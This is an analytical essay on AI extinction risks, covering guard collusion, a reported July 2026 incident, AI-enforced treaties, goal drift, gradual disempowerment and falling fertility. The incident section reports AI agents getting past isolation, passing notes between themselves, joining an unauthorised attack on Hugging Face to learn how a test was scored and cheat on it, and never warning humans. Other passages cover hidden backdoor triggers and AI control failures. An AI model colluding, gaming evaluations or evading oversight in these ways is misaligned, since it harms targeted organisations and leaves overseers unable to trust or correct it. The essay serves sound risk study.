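Collusion would be worse than a shared weakness, because the guards would then be working against people. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that AIs wouldn't need to be much more intelligent than people to defeat them. AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. Shulman's safe world would contain such a population. Having many guards would protect people from a single hostile AI but leave them almost helpless if the guards colluded, so people's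 safety would depend almost entirely on the guards' alignment. Slow change in the guards' goals over centuries is a separate problem.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence about how independently copies of current models behave. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software, and had tried to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated anyway. About 700 then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

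The agents acted more like a group than like hundreds of independent minds. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the main model was an internal one and that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that tried to delay, then was apparently convinced to join an experiment in which it would fail.

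Few agents dissented. A discussion thread, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, quotes one that declined to participate because it thought another agent's activity was malicious. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unofficial explainer, at least twenty agents asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. But METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 had tried to warn a human. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. So either the agents almost never raised alarms in such situations, or their decisions were closely linked, and both would be unacceptable in an AI meant to guard against hostile AI.

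This is weak evidence about mature aligned AI. The agents were not guards and had no instructions to report one another. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, notes that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' abilities, and that many agents believed their tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues confirm that some tasks were impossible because of mistakes. Most importantly, the agents did things their makers did not intend, so they weren't aligned. A system that reliably pursued its makers' goals would presumably have refused to join the attack, no matter how many other copies invited it.

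The incident is better evidence against the assumption that many separate copies will provide independent checks. Hundreds of agents started working together once they had a single means of communication. Designers could build stronger barriers, but they would also have to make the guards willing to disagree with each other.

The investigation also depended on AI. The investigators had far too much data to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change. His co-author Ajeya Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt to her "more than 50% of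 the way to full-blown AI takeover". Checking AI without AI's help would be far harder in a world with trillions of AGIs per person.

OpenAI found that agents had been leaving notes for each other during training since May, and Greenblatt mentions that the intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July, the end of the period he and his colleagues examined. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether instances of a model colluded in such cases, and whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour. The answers would help show whether collusion is a defect of current training methods or a more persistent problem.

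### Obedient AI and malicious owners

AI could also help cause extinction even if its alignment isn't faulty. If it is only intent-aligned, it will help an owner who wants to commit mass murder.

Shulman's argument still applies if the owner is one person with a few AIs, because that person would be just as outnumbered as a hostile AI. But the numbers would favor a malicious person who commands the guards. A head of government or company director who gave orders to most of the world's AI would have the trillions on his side.

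Shulman tries to rule this out by assuming that all military equipment is trustworthy and won't take part in a coup. For that to hold, the AI would have to refuse some orders from its own commanders. Somebody would have to decide in advance which ones, and stop the commanders from retraining the AI or replacing it with a more compliant model. Inspections by several parties might help, since no single commander could then change the AI in secret.

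Human rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate, but the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would need none of them. The paper adds that such an institution could still let people change the system by voting, but only if its designers chose to allow it, because the population would have no other way to force a change.

A successful seizure of power would usually pose a greater risk of tyranny than of extinction. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that an institution that did not rely on people could in principle replace all of them with aligned AIs, but calls this "wildly beyond the requirements for stability". A human ruler would presumably want to keep himself, his family and his supporters alive. He would also have a strong interest in stopping anyone else from making weapons that could kill him, which might even lower the yearly risk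 of extinction.

The risk of extinction is greatest while power is still contested, because a losing side might use weapons it would otherwise never use. It would also be high if control passed to a doomsday cult like Aum Shinrikyo. An ordinary tyrant might cause extinction by mistake, for example by ordering a dangerous experiment that nobody could stop.

Even if such people rarely came to power, the risk would add up over a long enough period. If one absolute ruler in 1,000 would choose to end humanity, and each ruled for 50 years, the yearly risk would be 1 in 50,000. Humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving ten thousand years under such rulers, but only about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving a million years. AI that refused an order to end humanity would remove this risk, but a perfectly obedient AI would not.

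## AI-enforced treaties, and whether they could hold for millennia

War could undo most of the protections that AGI might bring, because a government facing defeat might release an engineered disease or remove the restraints on its AI. If great powers fought one major war a century, and one such war in 1,000 killed everyone, the yearly risk of extinction from war would be 1 in 100,000. Humanity would then have a 90% chance of surviving ten thousand years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a million.

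### Why states cannot bind themselves today

War destroys things that both sides want, so they could usually do better by settling. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if two rational governments agreed on each side's chance of winning, they could divide what they were disputing in proportion to those chances instead of fighting. But even rational governments may fail to settle, because each knows things about its own strength that it can't reveal without helping the enemy. They also face what political scientists call a commitment problem, because nobody can force a sovereign state to keep its promises.

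Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, so each expects to gain 40 from a war. Both would prefer an equal split, which gives them 50 each. But one state is growing quickly, and in ten years it would have a 90% chance of winning. It would then expect 80 from a war and would accept nothing less, leaving its neighbour with 20 at most. The neighbour therefore does better by attacking now. The growing state could promise to respect an equal split forever, but both governments know it would gain by breaking that promise later.

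International bodies can do little about this. Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it finds trying to build nuclear weapons, but cannot force any country to comply. States do sometimes cooperate without an enforcer, as they did when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey shared out their waters by drawing lots and policed the system themselves. But a fisher who cheated did only a little damage, which the others could notice and repair, and that would be impossible after a violation that killed everyone.

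### How AI could enforce a ban

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could solve the commitment problem. Governments that disagree about many things could design AI systems together, give them the goals that all of them accept, and then give them enough military power to enforce the compromise. MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, describes how a single dominant power could enforce a constitution in this way, and argues that two countries could do much the same with a treaty. For a ban on certain weapons, the steps would be roughly these:

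1. The governments agree on the ban and align an AGI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Each government makes sure that all its military and police AI obeys the ban, and that this AI stops anyone from building machines that don't.
3. When a case is unclear, the treaty AGI decides it.
4. The governments keep copies of the AGI in several places, and sometimes reload the original to check that the working systems still have the same goals.

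In the two-state example, the growing state could now make a promise that its neighbour would believe, because its own weapons would not obey an order to break it. The growing state would agree because getting 50 without a war is better than the 40 it expects from a war today. The treaty doesn't require either government to become more trustworthy.

A treaty enforced by an AGI requires both governments to give up control of their armed forces in some circumstances, perhaps permanently. A government might accept this to ban weapons that could also kill its own people. It would be much more reluctant if the AGI might one day have to decide whether a new defensive system counted as a banned weapon.

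### What the parties would have to verify

MacAskill says both countries would need a way to verify that all their military and police AI was aligned with the treaty. He thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to understand an AGI from its neural weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it behaves. *AGI and Lock-in* is fairly optimistic about this, but only for an institution inspecting its own systems, and a rival government would have reasons to hide things.

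Besides reading the weights, inspectors would have to confirm that the system they had read was the one running the missiles, and that nobody could change it after they left. A computer can easily check that two copies of the weights match exactly, but confirming that a weapon is using the approved copy is harder, because that depends on the hardware and on who has access to it.

Inspectors would also have to search for machines that a government had not declared. Suppose they have an even chance each year of finding any given secret site. A missile factory that needs ten years to build an arsenal would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying hidden that long, while a laboratory that needs six months to make a deadly disease would have a 71% chance. Verification is therefore most promising for weapons that take a long time and a lot of equipment to make, but some of the worst future weapons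 may be quick to make with little equipment.

A government helping to build the treaty AGI might also plant a hidden trigger in it, such as a pair of prime numbers that no tester could guess. Building the system jointly would make this harder, because each side could watch the other's engineers and supply some of the training data and tests. But each side would probably have to rely on AI to understand what it saw.

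Openness can itself be dangerous. Assadi points out that the United States might struggle to prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing something that would help an enemy prevent it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help, although a proof about a set of data cannot show that a government supplied all the data. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, could also show whether a leader was bluffing in a crisis. Assadi presents both technologies only as possibilities.

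### One dominant power or several

A single institution that controlled the whole world would not need a treaty with anyone. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly considers this case because it is the easiest one for showing that lasting stability is feasible. The difficulty is establishing such an institution. Assadi describes two ways it could happen. National elites could gradually hand power to global bodies, or a single country could conquer the rest.

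Conquest might become possible if AI made one economy grow much faster than the others. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi notes that a similar jump could take a country from 15% to about 95%. MacAskill also expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others after an explosion in AI capabilities. But countries with only 5% of world output might still have considerable leverage if they had nuclear weapons. An attempt at conquest could therefore start the kind of war that a world government is supposed to prevent. The attempt would add a one-time transition risk, but the yearly risk might be lower afterwards.

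Several powers could instead keep the peace if defending territory were much easier than attacking it. MacAskill calls this defence-dominance and argues that it could preserve a balance of power indefinitely if it lasted until technological maturity, when no new weapon would emerge to upset the balance. Earlier periods of defence-dominance, such as the age of castles, ended when someone found a better way to attack.

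Defence-dominance may also fail to protect against extinction. It makes conquest hard, but someone who wants to kill everyone does not need to conquer land. Several well-defended powers would still need an enforceable ban on weapons that could cross their borders without an army.

| | One dominant institution | Several powers with a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | Only if the institution splits | If the treaty fails |
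| Who checks the AI | The institution itself | Each power checks the others |
| A flaw in the AI | Could affect the whole world at once | May stay within one country, if the designs differ |
| Tyranny | Could cover the whole world | Could still last within one country |

If countries jointly built one treaty AGI and installed it everywhere, they would lose the advantage in the third row, because they would all depend on the same design.

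### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, so the title does not mean the talks are only about machines smarter than people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments as saying they will discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The talks are not binding, and neither is the White House accord on AI from the same month, which is voluntary.

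The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

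These agreements could prevent a war that starts with a misunderstanding, such as one government mistaking an AI accident for an attack. They do not address the commitment problem, because none of the reported terms provides for inspections or penalties. Competition has also continued. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, and that China opposed them.

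The understanding on military AI might make an AI-enforced treaty harder to design. Such a treaty works because the machines can refuse a human commander's order. A ban on autonomous attacks would still let them refuse to fire, but punishing a country that broke the treaty would be a major military action, which a human would have to approve. A government could then protect itself or an ally by withholding approval.

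### Why past institutions ended

No political arrangement has ever lasted ten thousand years. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Samuel Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of ancient empires fit an exponential distribution with an average of about 220 years. An old empire was about as likely to collapse in the next year as a young one, so the empires he studied showed no sign of the Lindy effect.

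Suppose a treaty was as durable as one of these empires, and each time it broke down there was a 1 in 100 chance of extinction before the states restored it. The yearly risk would be 1 in 22,000, and humanity would have a 63% chance of surviving ten thousand years. To bring the yearly risk down to 1 in 100 million, the treaty could break down only once in a million years on average.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that past instability is weak evidence about institutions run by AGI, because AGI could remove its main causes, including foreign intervention. Adolf Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other countries destroyed it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system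 partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to invade it or to make its own system look worse by comparison.

Leaders also died, and their successors wanted different things. AGI systems need not age, and people could restore them from copies after an accident. New technology also changed what people valued. Farming favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These changes would stop at technological maturity, or sooner if one group was already so dominant that no invention could help its rivals enough to threaten it.

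The last cause was revolt, which often succeeded because soldiers or police joined in or stood aside. Aligned AI would do neither.

Removing only some of these causes would help little. If the four causes had contributed equally to the collapse of empires, removing three of them would have raised the average lifetime from 220 years to 880. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Sandberg suggesting that if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, because something else would soon remove him. For a treaty to last a million years, AGI would have to deal with every important cause of collapse, including any that did not matter when empires lasted two centuries.

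### Copying a goal without errors

To carry out its purpose, an institution has to preserve it, but written laws preserve only part of what their writers meant. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, left no record of what they would have thought about most modern inventions. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing an entire mind instead, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could ask it what the founders would have wanted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

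Such a mind would be a digital file, which people can protect extremely well by keeping several copies and replacing any that fail. Suppose there are five copies at separate sites, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction on any given day, and people replace a lost copy by the next day. The chance of losing all five on a given day is 1 in 10¹⁵. Over a million years, or about 365 million days, the chance of this ever happening is about 1 in 3 million.

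The same approach works for small errors, such as a single wrong digit. A computer can store each digit several times and correct any copy that differs from the majority. It can also run each step of a calculation on several pieces of hardware and use the most common answer. *AGI and Lock-in* reports that the extra computation is manageable. With these safeguards, a calculation with *w* steps needs computation proportional to *w* × log *w*, so the amount per step grows only slowly as the calculation gets longer.

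The copies must fail independently, and somebody must still be there to repair them, which is harder to ensure than the copying itself. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a war destroyed all five sites, the file would have practically no chance of lasting a million years.

### Asking the original to judge new cases

Even a perfect copy of the treaty AGI would have to learn about things its makers had never seen, such as new weapons, to decide whether the ban covers them, and that learning might change its goals. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting a fresh copy of the original for each important decision and telling it only what it needs to know. Each copy would then start with the original goals, without any drift from centuries of earlier work.

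Somebody would still have to choose what to tell the AI, and that choice might decide the verdict. The paper's answer is to start many fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders and with different summaries, and let them discuss the case. If their verdicts depend on the order of the arguments, something has gone wrong. Another warning sign would be a copy that knew little about the case, heard a fair summary of the verdict, and was sure the verdict broke a rule the founders never wanted broken.

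The judges could then vote. Suppose there are 11 of them and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least six are. There are 462 ways to choose six judges out of 11, so the chance of exactly six errors is

462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.4 in 10 billion

and the chance of seven or more is so small that it hardly changes the total. But now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the case involves a flaw that all the judges share, so that they all get it wrong together.

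| Number of judges | Chance of a wrong majority if all errors are independent | With a 1 in 10,000 shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

The shared flaw makes a wrong verdict by 11 judges more than 200,000 times as likely, and adding more judges would not help. Giving the copies different summaries would make some of their errors independent, but not errors that come from the original design.

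How much this matters over a long period depends on the kind of flaw. If the treaty AGI had to decide one vital case a year, and each new case had a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a flaw, it would give a wrong verdict about once every 10,000 years. If instead the design was either sound or faulty from the start, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, the total risk would stay at 1 in 10,000 however many cases it decided. Long testing before the treaty came into force would be much more useful against a faulty design than against rare cases that nobody had imagined.

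### Whether learning would change an AI's goals

An AGI's goals would be easier to preserve if they were stored separately from its knowledge. Engineers could then protect the goals like any other file, and the AGI could keep learning without changing them. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that it may not be possible to build AGI this way. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experiences sometimes change them. The meaning of a goal can also shift as an AI comes to understand the world differently. For example, an AGI told to protect humans might have to decide whether that includes people with partly artificial brains.

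The resets and tests that the paper recommends for AI guards would help here too. But testing is also risky, because a tester might have to see the same information that changed the AI it was testing, and could be changed too. The paper suggests that even if most testers were changed this way, the few that weren't could raise the alarm and have everyone reset. This works only if at least one tester is unaffected and the others don't stop it from raising the alarm.

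*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. It describes its arguments about storage, and about keeping a dominant institution in power, as solid, but expresses less certainty about alignment and drift. It reports no known credible objection to complete stability, but does not claim to have ruled out every way that goals could change. This level of confidence is reasonable for a claim about feasibility, but far below what a 99% chance of lasting a million years would require.

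There is also a moral problem. It would be terrible to reset a human mind every day and test it in thousands of fake emergencies. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that the same might be true of AGI, but suggests that people might be able to design minds that such treatment would not harm.

### Rules that stop fitting the world

A treaty that never changes can fail when new weapons are invented. If it listed every dangerous weapon known in 2050, for example, it would not ban one invented in 2150. A ban on "any weapon capable of killing everyone" would cover the new weapon, but the AGI would have to decide which inventions counted, and the founders might have disagreed with its decisions.

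Goals that fit together today may also conflict later. *AGI and Lock-in* imagines an institution that aims to stay in power, do what its population wants, and not interfere with what people believe. If a new technology led the population to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of these goals. Even if it remembered its original goals perfectly, it would not know from them which one to give up.

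An institution could avoid such dilemmas by preventing new ideas. According to the paper, it could stop all philosophical work that might lead to drift, teach simple AIs to recognise and avoid troublesome arguments, or halt technological progress. The paper expresses the most confidence about stability over millions of years, partly because such a civilisation could do without further progress. Halting progress would also remove the risk from new inventions. But a civilisation that stopped too early might never develop a defence against a natural pandemic or an asteroid, or a way to leave the Earth before it became uninhabitable. It would also have no way to correct a mistake in the treaty.

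A better design might resist every change except those that people had decided to allow. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests allowing changes that come from democratic voting or moral reflection, for example. An amendment process would let the treaty adapt but also give its opponents a lawful way to end it. If people voted once a century on whether to keep the ban, and each vote had a 1% chance of repealing it, the ban would last about ten thousand years on average.

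### Competition under a treaty

States might keep a treaty and still end up in danger by competing in ways it did not forbid. In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be a past example. Early farmers were less well fed and more often sick than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming could therefore spread even if nobody thought it was a better way to live. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or became farmers themselves.

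Restraint could disappear in the same way if it slowed economic growth. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and one grows at 2% a year because it inspects its AI carefully, while the other inspects less carefully and grows at 3%. The less careful country would be 2.7 times as rich after a century and about 130 times as rich after five centuries. The careful country would be under great pressure to copy its rival long before then. An enforced treaty could remove this pressure by imposing the same inspections on both, but only for the practices it covered. It would also have to cover every country, since any that stayed out could grow at the faster rate.

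Competition might also change who the parties are. Assadi considers a future in which digital minds make most decisions and can easily copy and modify themselves. Minds that worked harder or cared about fewer other things would tend to multiply. Nearly everyone the treaty AGI governed could gradually come to have quite different goals from the people who signed the treaty, even if the AGI itself stayed the same.

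MacAskill expects the world to become more stable once invention ends, but Assadi gives a reason to doubt this. Technology now changes so quickly that no way of organising a society has time to displace the others before conditions change again. If technology stopped changing, societies could compete under the same conditions for thousands of years, long enough for one way of organising to displace the rest. Both points seem right, because the end of invention would prevent sudden upheavals but give slow competition more time. A treaty would therefore still need active enforcement at technological maturity.

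Assadi argues that it is hard to see how anyone could prevent an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defence. If that is right, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong coordination in that case, and a 50% chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. These numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. An evolutionary future would mean that nobody could deliberately keep the risk of extinction low, though it need not end in extinction.

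### Which arrangements would last

MacAskill thinks events within the lifetimes of people alive today are reasonably likely to shape the very distant future. Besides AGI-enforced institutions, he says this could happen through rulers who never die, new generations designed to share their parents' values, or people who alter their own minds so that they can never change certain beliefs. He thinks such arrangements would be especially durable if one power dominated the world or if defence remained much easier than attack.

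He also argues that people could build a permanent institution in stages. A government might first secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the chance of failure changes from one period to the next. Reaching a million years would take 17 periods. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each one, it would have only a 17% chance of lasting that long, and would be certain to fall eventually. If that chance started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have an 81% chance of lasting forever. So besides doubling the length of each period, it would have to keep improving its defences faster than new problems appeared.

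MacAskill is mainly concerned with whether values last. He points out that some values of the American founders have survived for more than 250 years in a modified but recognisable form, and might survive much longer if the United States led the development of superintelligence. A treaty would have to meet a stricter standard. If a weapons ban changed as much as those values have, it might fail to prevent extinction, because a single exception could be enough to allow it.

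Rival institutions could also destabilise each other. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's paper, asked whether several undying institutions with conflicting values would fight, with natural selection determining which survived. MacAskill would presumably answer that strong defences could keep them apart. But as in war between states, such defences would protect territory better than they would protect against a weapon meant to kill everyone.

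### Stable tyranny

The methods that could preserve a weapons ban could also preserve a dictatorship. MacAskill imagines Joseph Stalin copying his mind and filling the government, the police and the army with the copies. Unless outsiders intervened, such a regime could last indefinitely. It might not need much surveillance, because a future dictator could design a population that sincerely supported him.

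Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe even if it kept humanity safe from extinction. Suppose that humanity has a 30% chance of extinction without a world government. With one, the chance of extinction falls to 1%, but there is a 25% chance that the government becomes a permanent tyranny. The total risk of existential catastrophe would fall only from 30% to 26%, so the world would be hardly any closer to what Ord calls existential security, even though humanity would be much more likely to survive indefinitely.

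If people refused to build any lasting institution, someone could still impose bad values permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that some stability may be necessary to prevent this, and that people might want to protect basic human rights in the same way as a weapons ban. If the world had even a small chance each year of falling into a permanent tyranny, it would almost certainly do so eventually unless something prevented it.

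A treaty limited to weapons of mass destruction would be less dangerous than a complete constitution, because it would leave people free to change everything else. But enforcing even a narrow ban could require broad powers. If a few people in an ordinary laboratory could make a disease that killed everyone, somebody would have to watch every laboratory. MacAskill notes that governments would have good reasons to introduce widespread surveillance during rapid AI progress, because it could prevent catastrophes, but that it would also help them stay in power. Using inspectors from several rival countries might make it harder for any one government to misuse the system, but would also make it harder to act quickly against a real threat.

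## Whether humans could die out while their civilisation continues

An AI-enforced treaty could last a million years, even if the humans it was meant to protect had died out. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions whose AI does all the essential work, so they could outlive the people who founded them. Humans might die out without a war, a plague or a violent takeover by AI. They might lose income and influence until they could no longer support themselves, have too few children for many generations, or choose to become digital or heavily altered beings.

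### Economies and states that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because these systems depend on people. People also steer them deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, but a strike works only if the employer needs the workers.

About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. AI-run businesses might also bid up the price of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities.

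Governments would have less reason to look after their citizens if they no longer needed them as taxpayers, officials or soldiers. States funded mainly by oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their people. AI could also keep spreading beliefs that badly harm their followers. In the past, such beliefs tended to disappear along with the people who held them.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

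People could lose influence over their civilisation without dying out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the two outcomes and adds that depending on AI need not lead to disempowerment. Suppose the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size while people's share of it fell to 0.01%. They would still have a tenth of today's output, enough for 800 million people at today's average income. If the things they needed also became 1,000 times as expensive, there would be enough for only 800,000. So extinction would require that people lose nearly everything and that nobody with power is willing to spare them a little.

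Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AGI in a way that led to extinction, with the last deaths most likely in the 2040s. He expects automated industries to become able to sustain an economy without humans, and people to die from pollution, resource depletion or war. The 50% is his personal estimate, and the general argument about incentives doesn't come close to establishing a number that high.

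### Whether obedient AI would prevent this

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its operator would not be enough, because society can drift away from human interests even if every AI does what its operator asked.

Suppose 100 companies each pay their workers $100, and the workers spread their spending evenly across all the companies. A company that replaces its workers with AI costing $20 saves $80 and loses only $1 in sales. An aligned AI would correctly tell the owner that this would be profitable. But if every company did it, each would save $80 but lose $100 in sales, unless it found other customers, such as AI-run businesses.

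*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives a smaller example. A manager's AI assistant keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work, although the assistant is serving its user and has no bad intentions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams might win by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

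The main objection is that somebody would still own the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that if AI earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If it did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. The notes argue that power might become extremely concentrated, but that the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would probably keep it, because they would have truthful AI to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

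Ownership is a weaker protection than this suggests, because it lasts only while somebody enforces it. England's landed aristocracy was rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Since those entrepreneurs were also human, anyone arguing that all humans would lose power has to explain why AI would come to own property itself, or why it would stop acting for its owners.

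The notes describe one way this could happen. Many companies compete to sell AI, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People also start to think it's fine for AI to spend resources on its own worthless projects. Those who object use less AI and so fall behind. The AI never tries to seize power, but it is still somewhat misaligned. According to the notes, this misalignment would probably not last, since millions of AIs could be working on alignment in the meantime.

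People might also use politics to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal scheme for AI-run companies, argues in reply to Kulveit and colleagues that humans would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That would help only if AI could not vote, and *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and eventually outnumber human voters.

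In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He is probably right that people would resist, at least while they still had labour to withhold and votes that counted. Later, AI police might be able to stop protests before they began. Resistance could also reduce this danger but increase another by causing serious conflict.

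Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on what AI can own, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They admit that countries that adopt strict limits could fall behind those that don't. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic response, identifies no good solution.

Obedient AI therefore wouldn't stop most people from losing their influence, but it would probably leave some people in charge, and they would want to stay alive. If everyone else died out, humanity's survival would depend on whether this small group had enough children.

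### Too few children

If women have *f* children each on average, each generation is about *f*/2 times the size of the one before. The true ratio is slightly lower, because some children die young and slightly more than half of babies are boys. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about three-quarters the size of the last, so after *g* generations a population of 8 billion has shrunk to

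8 billion × 0.75^*g*

This comes to about 1 million after 31 generations, or a little over 900 years if a generation is 30 years.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) notes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that a population with too few births to replace itself will eventually disappear. A lack of genetic diversity could doom it sooner, and the minimum population needed to avoid this may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000.

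| Children per woman | Years until 1 million people are left | Until 40,000 | Until 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2,600 | 3,500 | 5,100 |
| 1.5 | 940 | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| 1.0 | 390 | 530 | 770 |

The yearly risk of extinction from low fertility would be practically zero for centuries, then rise towards certainty, so a constant hazard rate describes it badly. Other dangers would grow as the population shrank, because a disaster too small to kill 8 billion people might still kill the last 40,000.

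These figures depend on fertility staying low everywhere. Suppose 1% of people belonged to communities that averaged three children per woman, and their children did the same. Those communities would grow by half each generation while everyone else shrank by a quarter. They would be the majority after seven generations, and the world's population would never fall much below 2.3 billion. But the communities would grow only if more than two-thirds of their children kept up the custom.

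AI might make that harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to supply unlimited affection and companionship, which some people might prefer to a partner or a family. In a scenario Torres calls unlikely, a superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity disappears in about 120 years. An aligned AI presumably wouldn't try this, but AI companions could reduce fertility without anyone intending it.

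Longer lives would delay the decline without stopping it. Suppose women had 1.5 children each, and everyone lived to 160 instead of 80 but still had children at the same ages. The population would eventually be about three times as large as otherwise, because the extra old people would come from earlier, larger generations, but this would delay the decline by only about 120 years. Curing ageing would delay it far longer. If accidents and other causes together gave each person a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, people would live 2,000 years on average. Even if nobody ever had another child, the last of 8 billion people would die after about 47,000 years, which is far longer than recorded history but less than a twentieth of a million years.

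People who lived that long would still need about two children per woman to replace themselves, but they would have centuries in which to have them. If they also stayed fertile, a small change late in life in how many children they wanted could be enough to reach that average.

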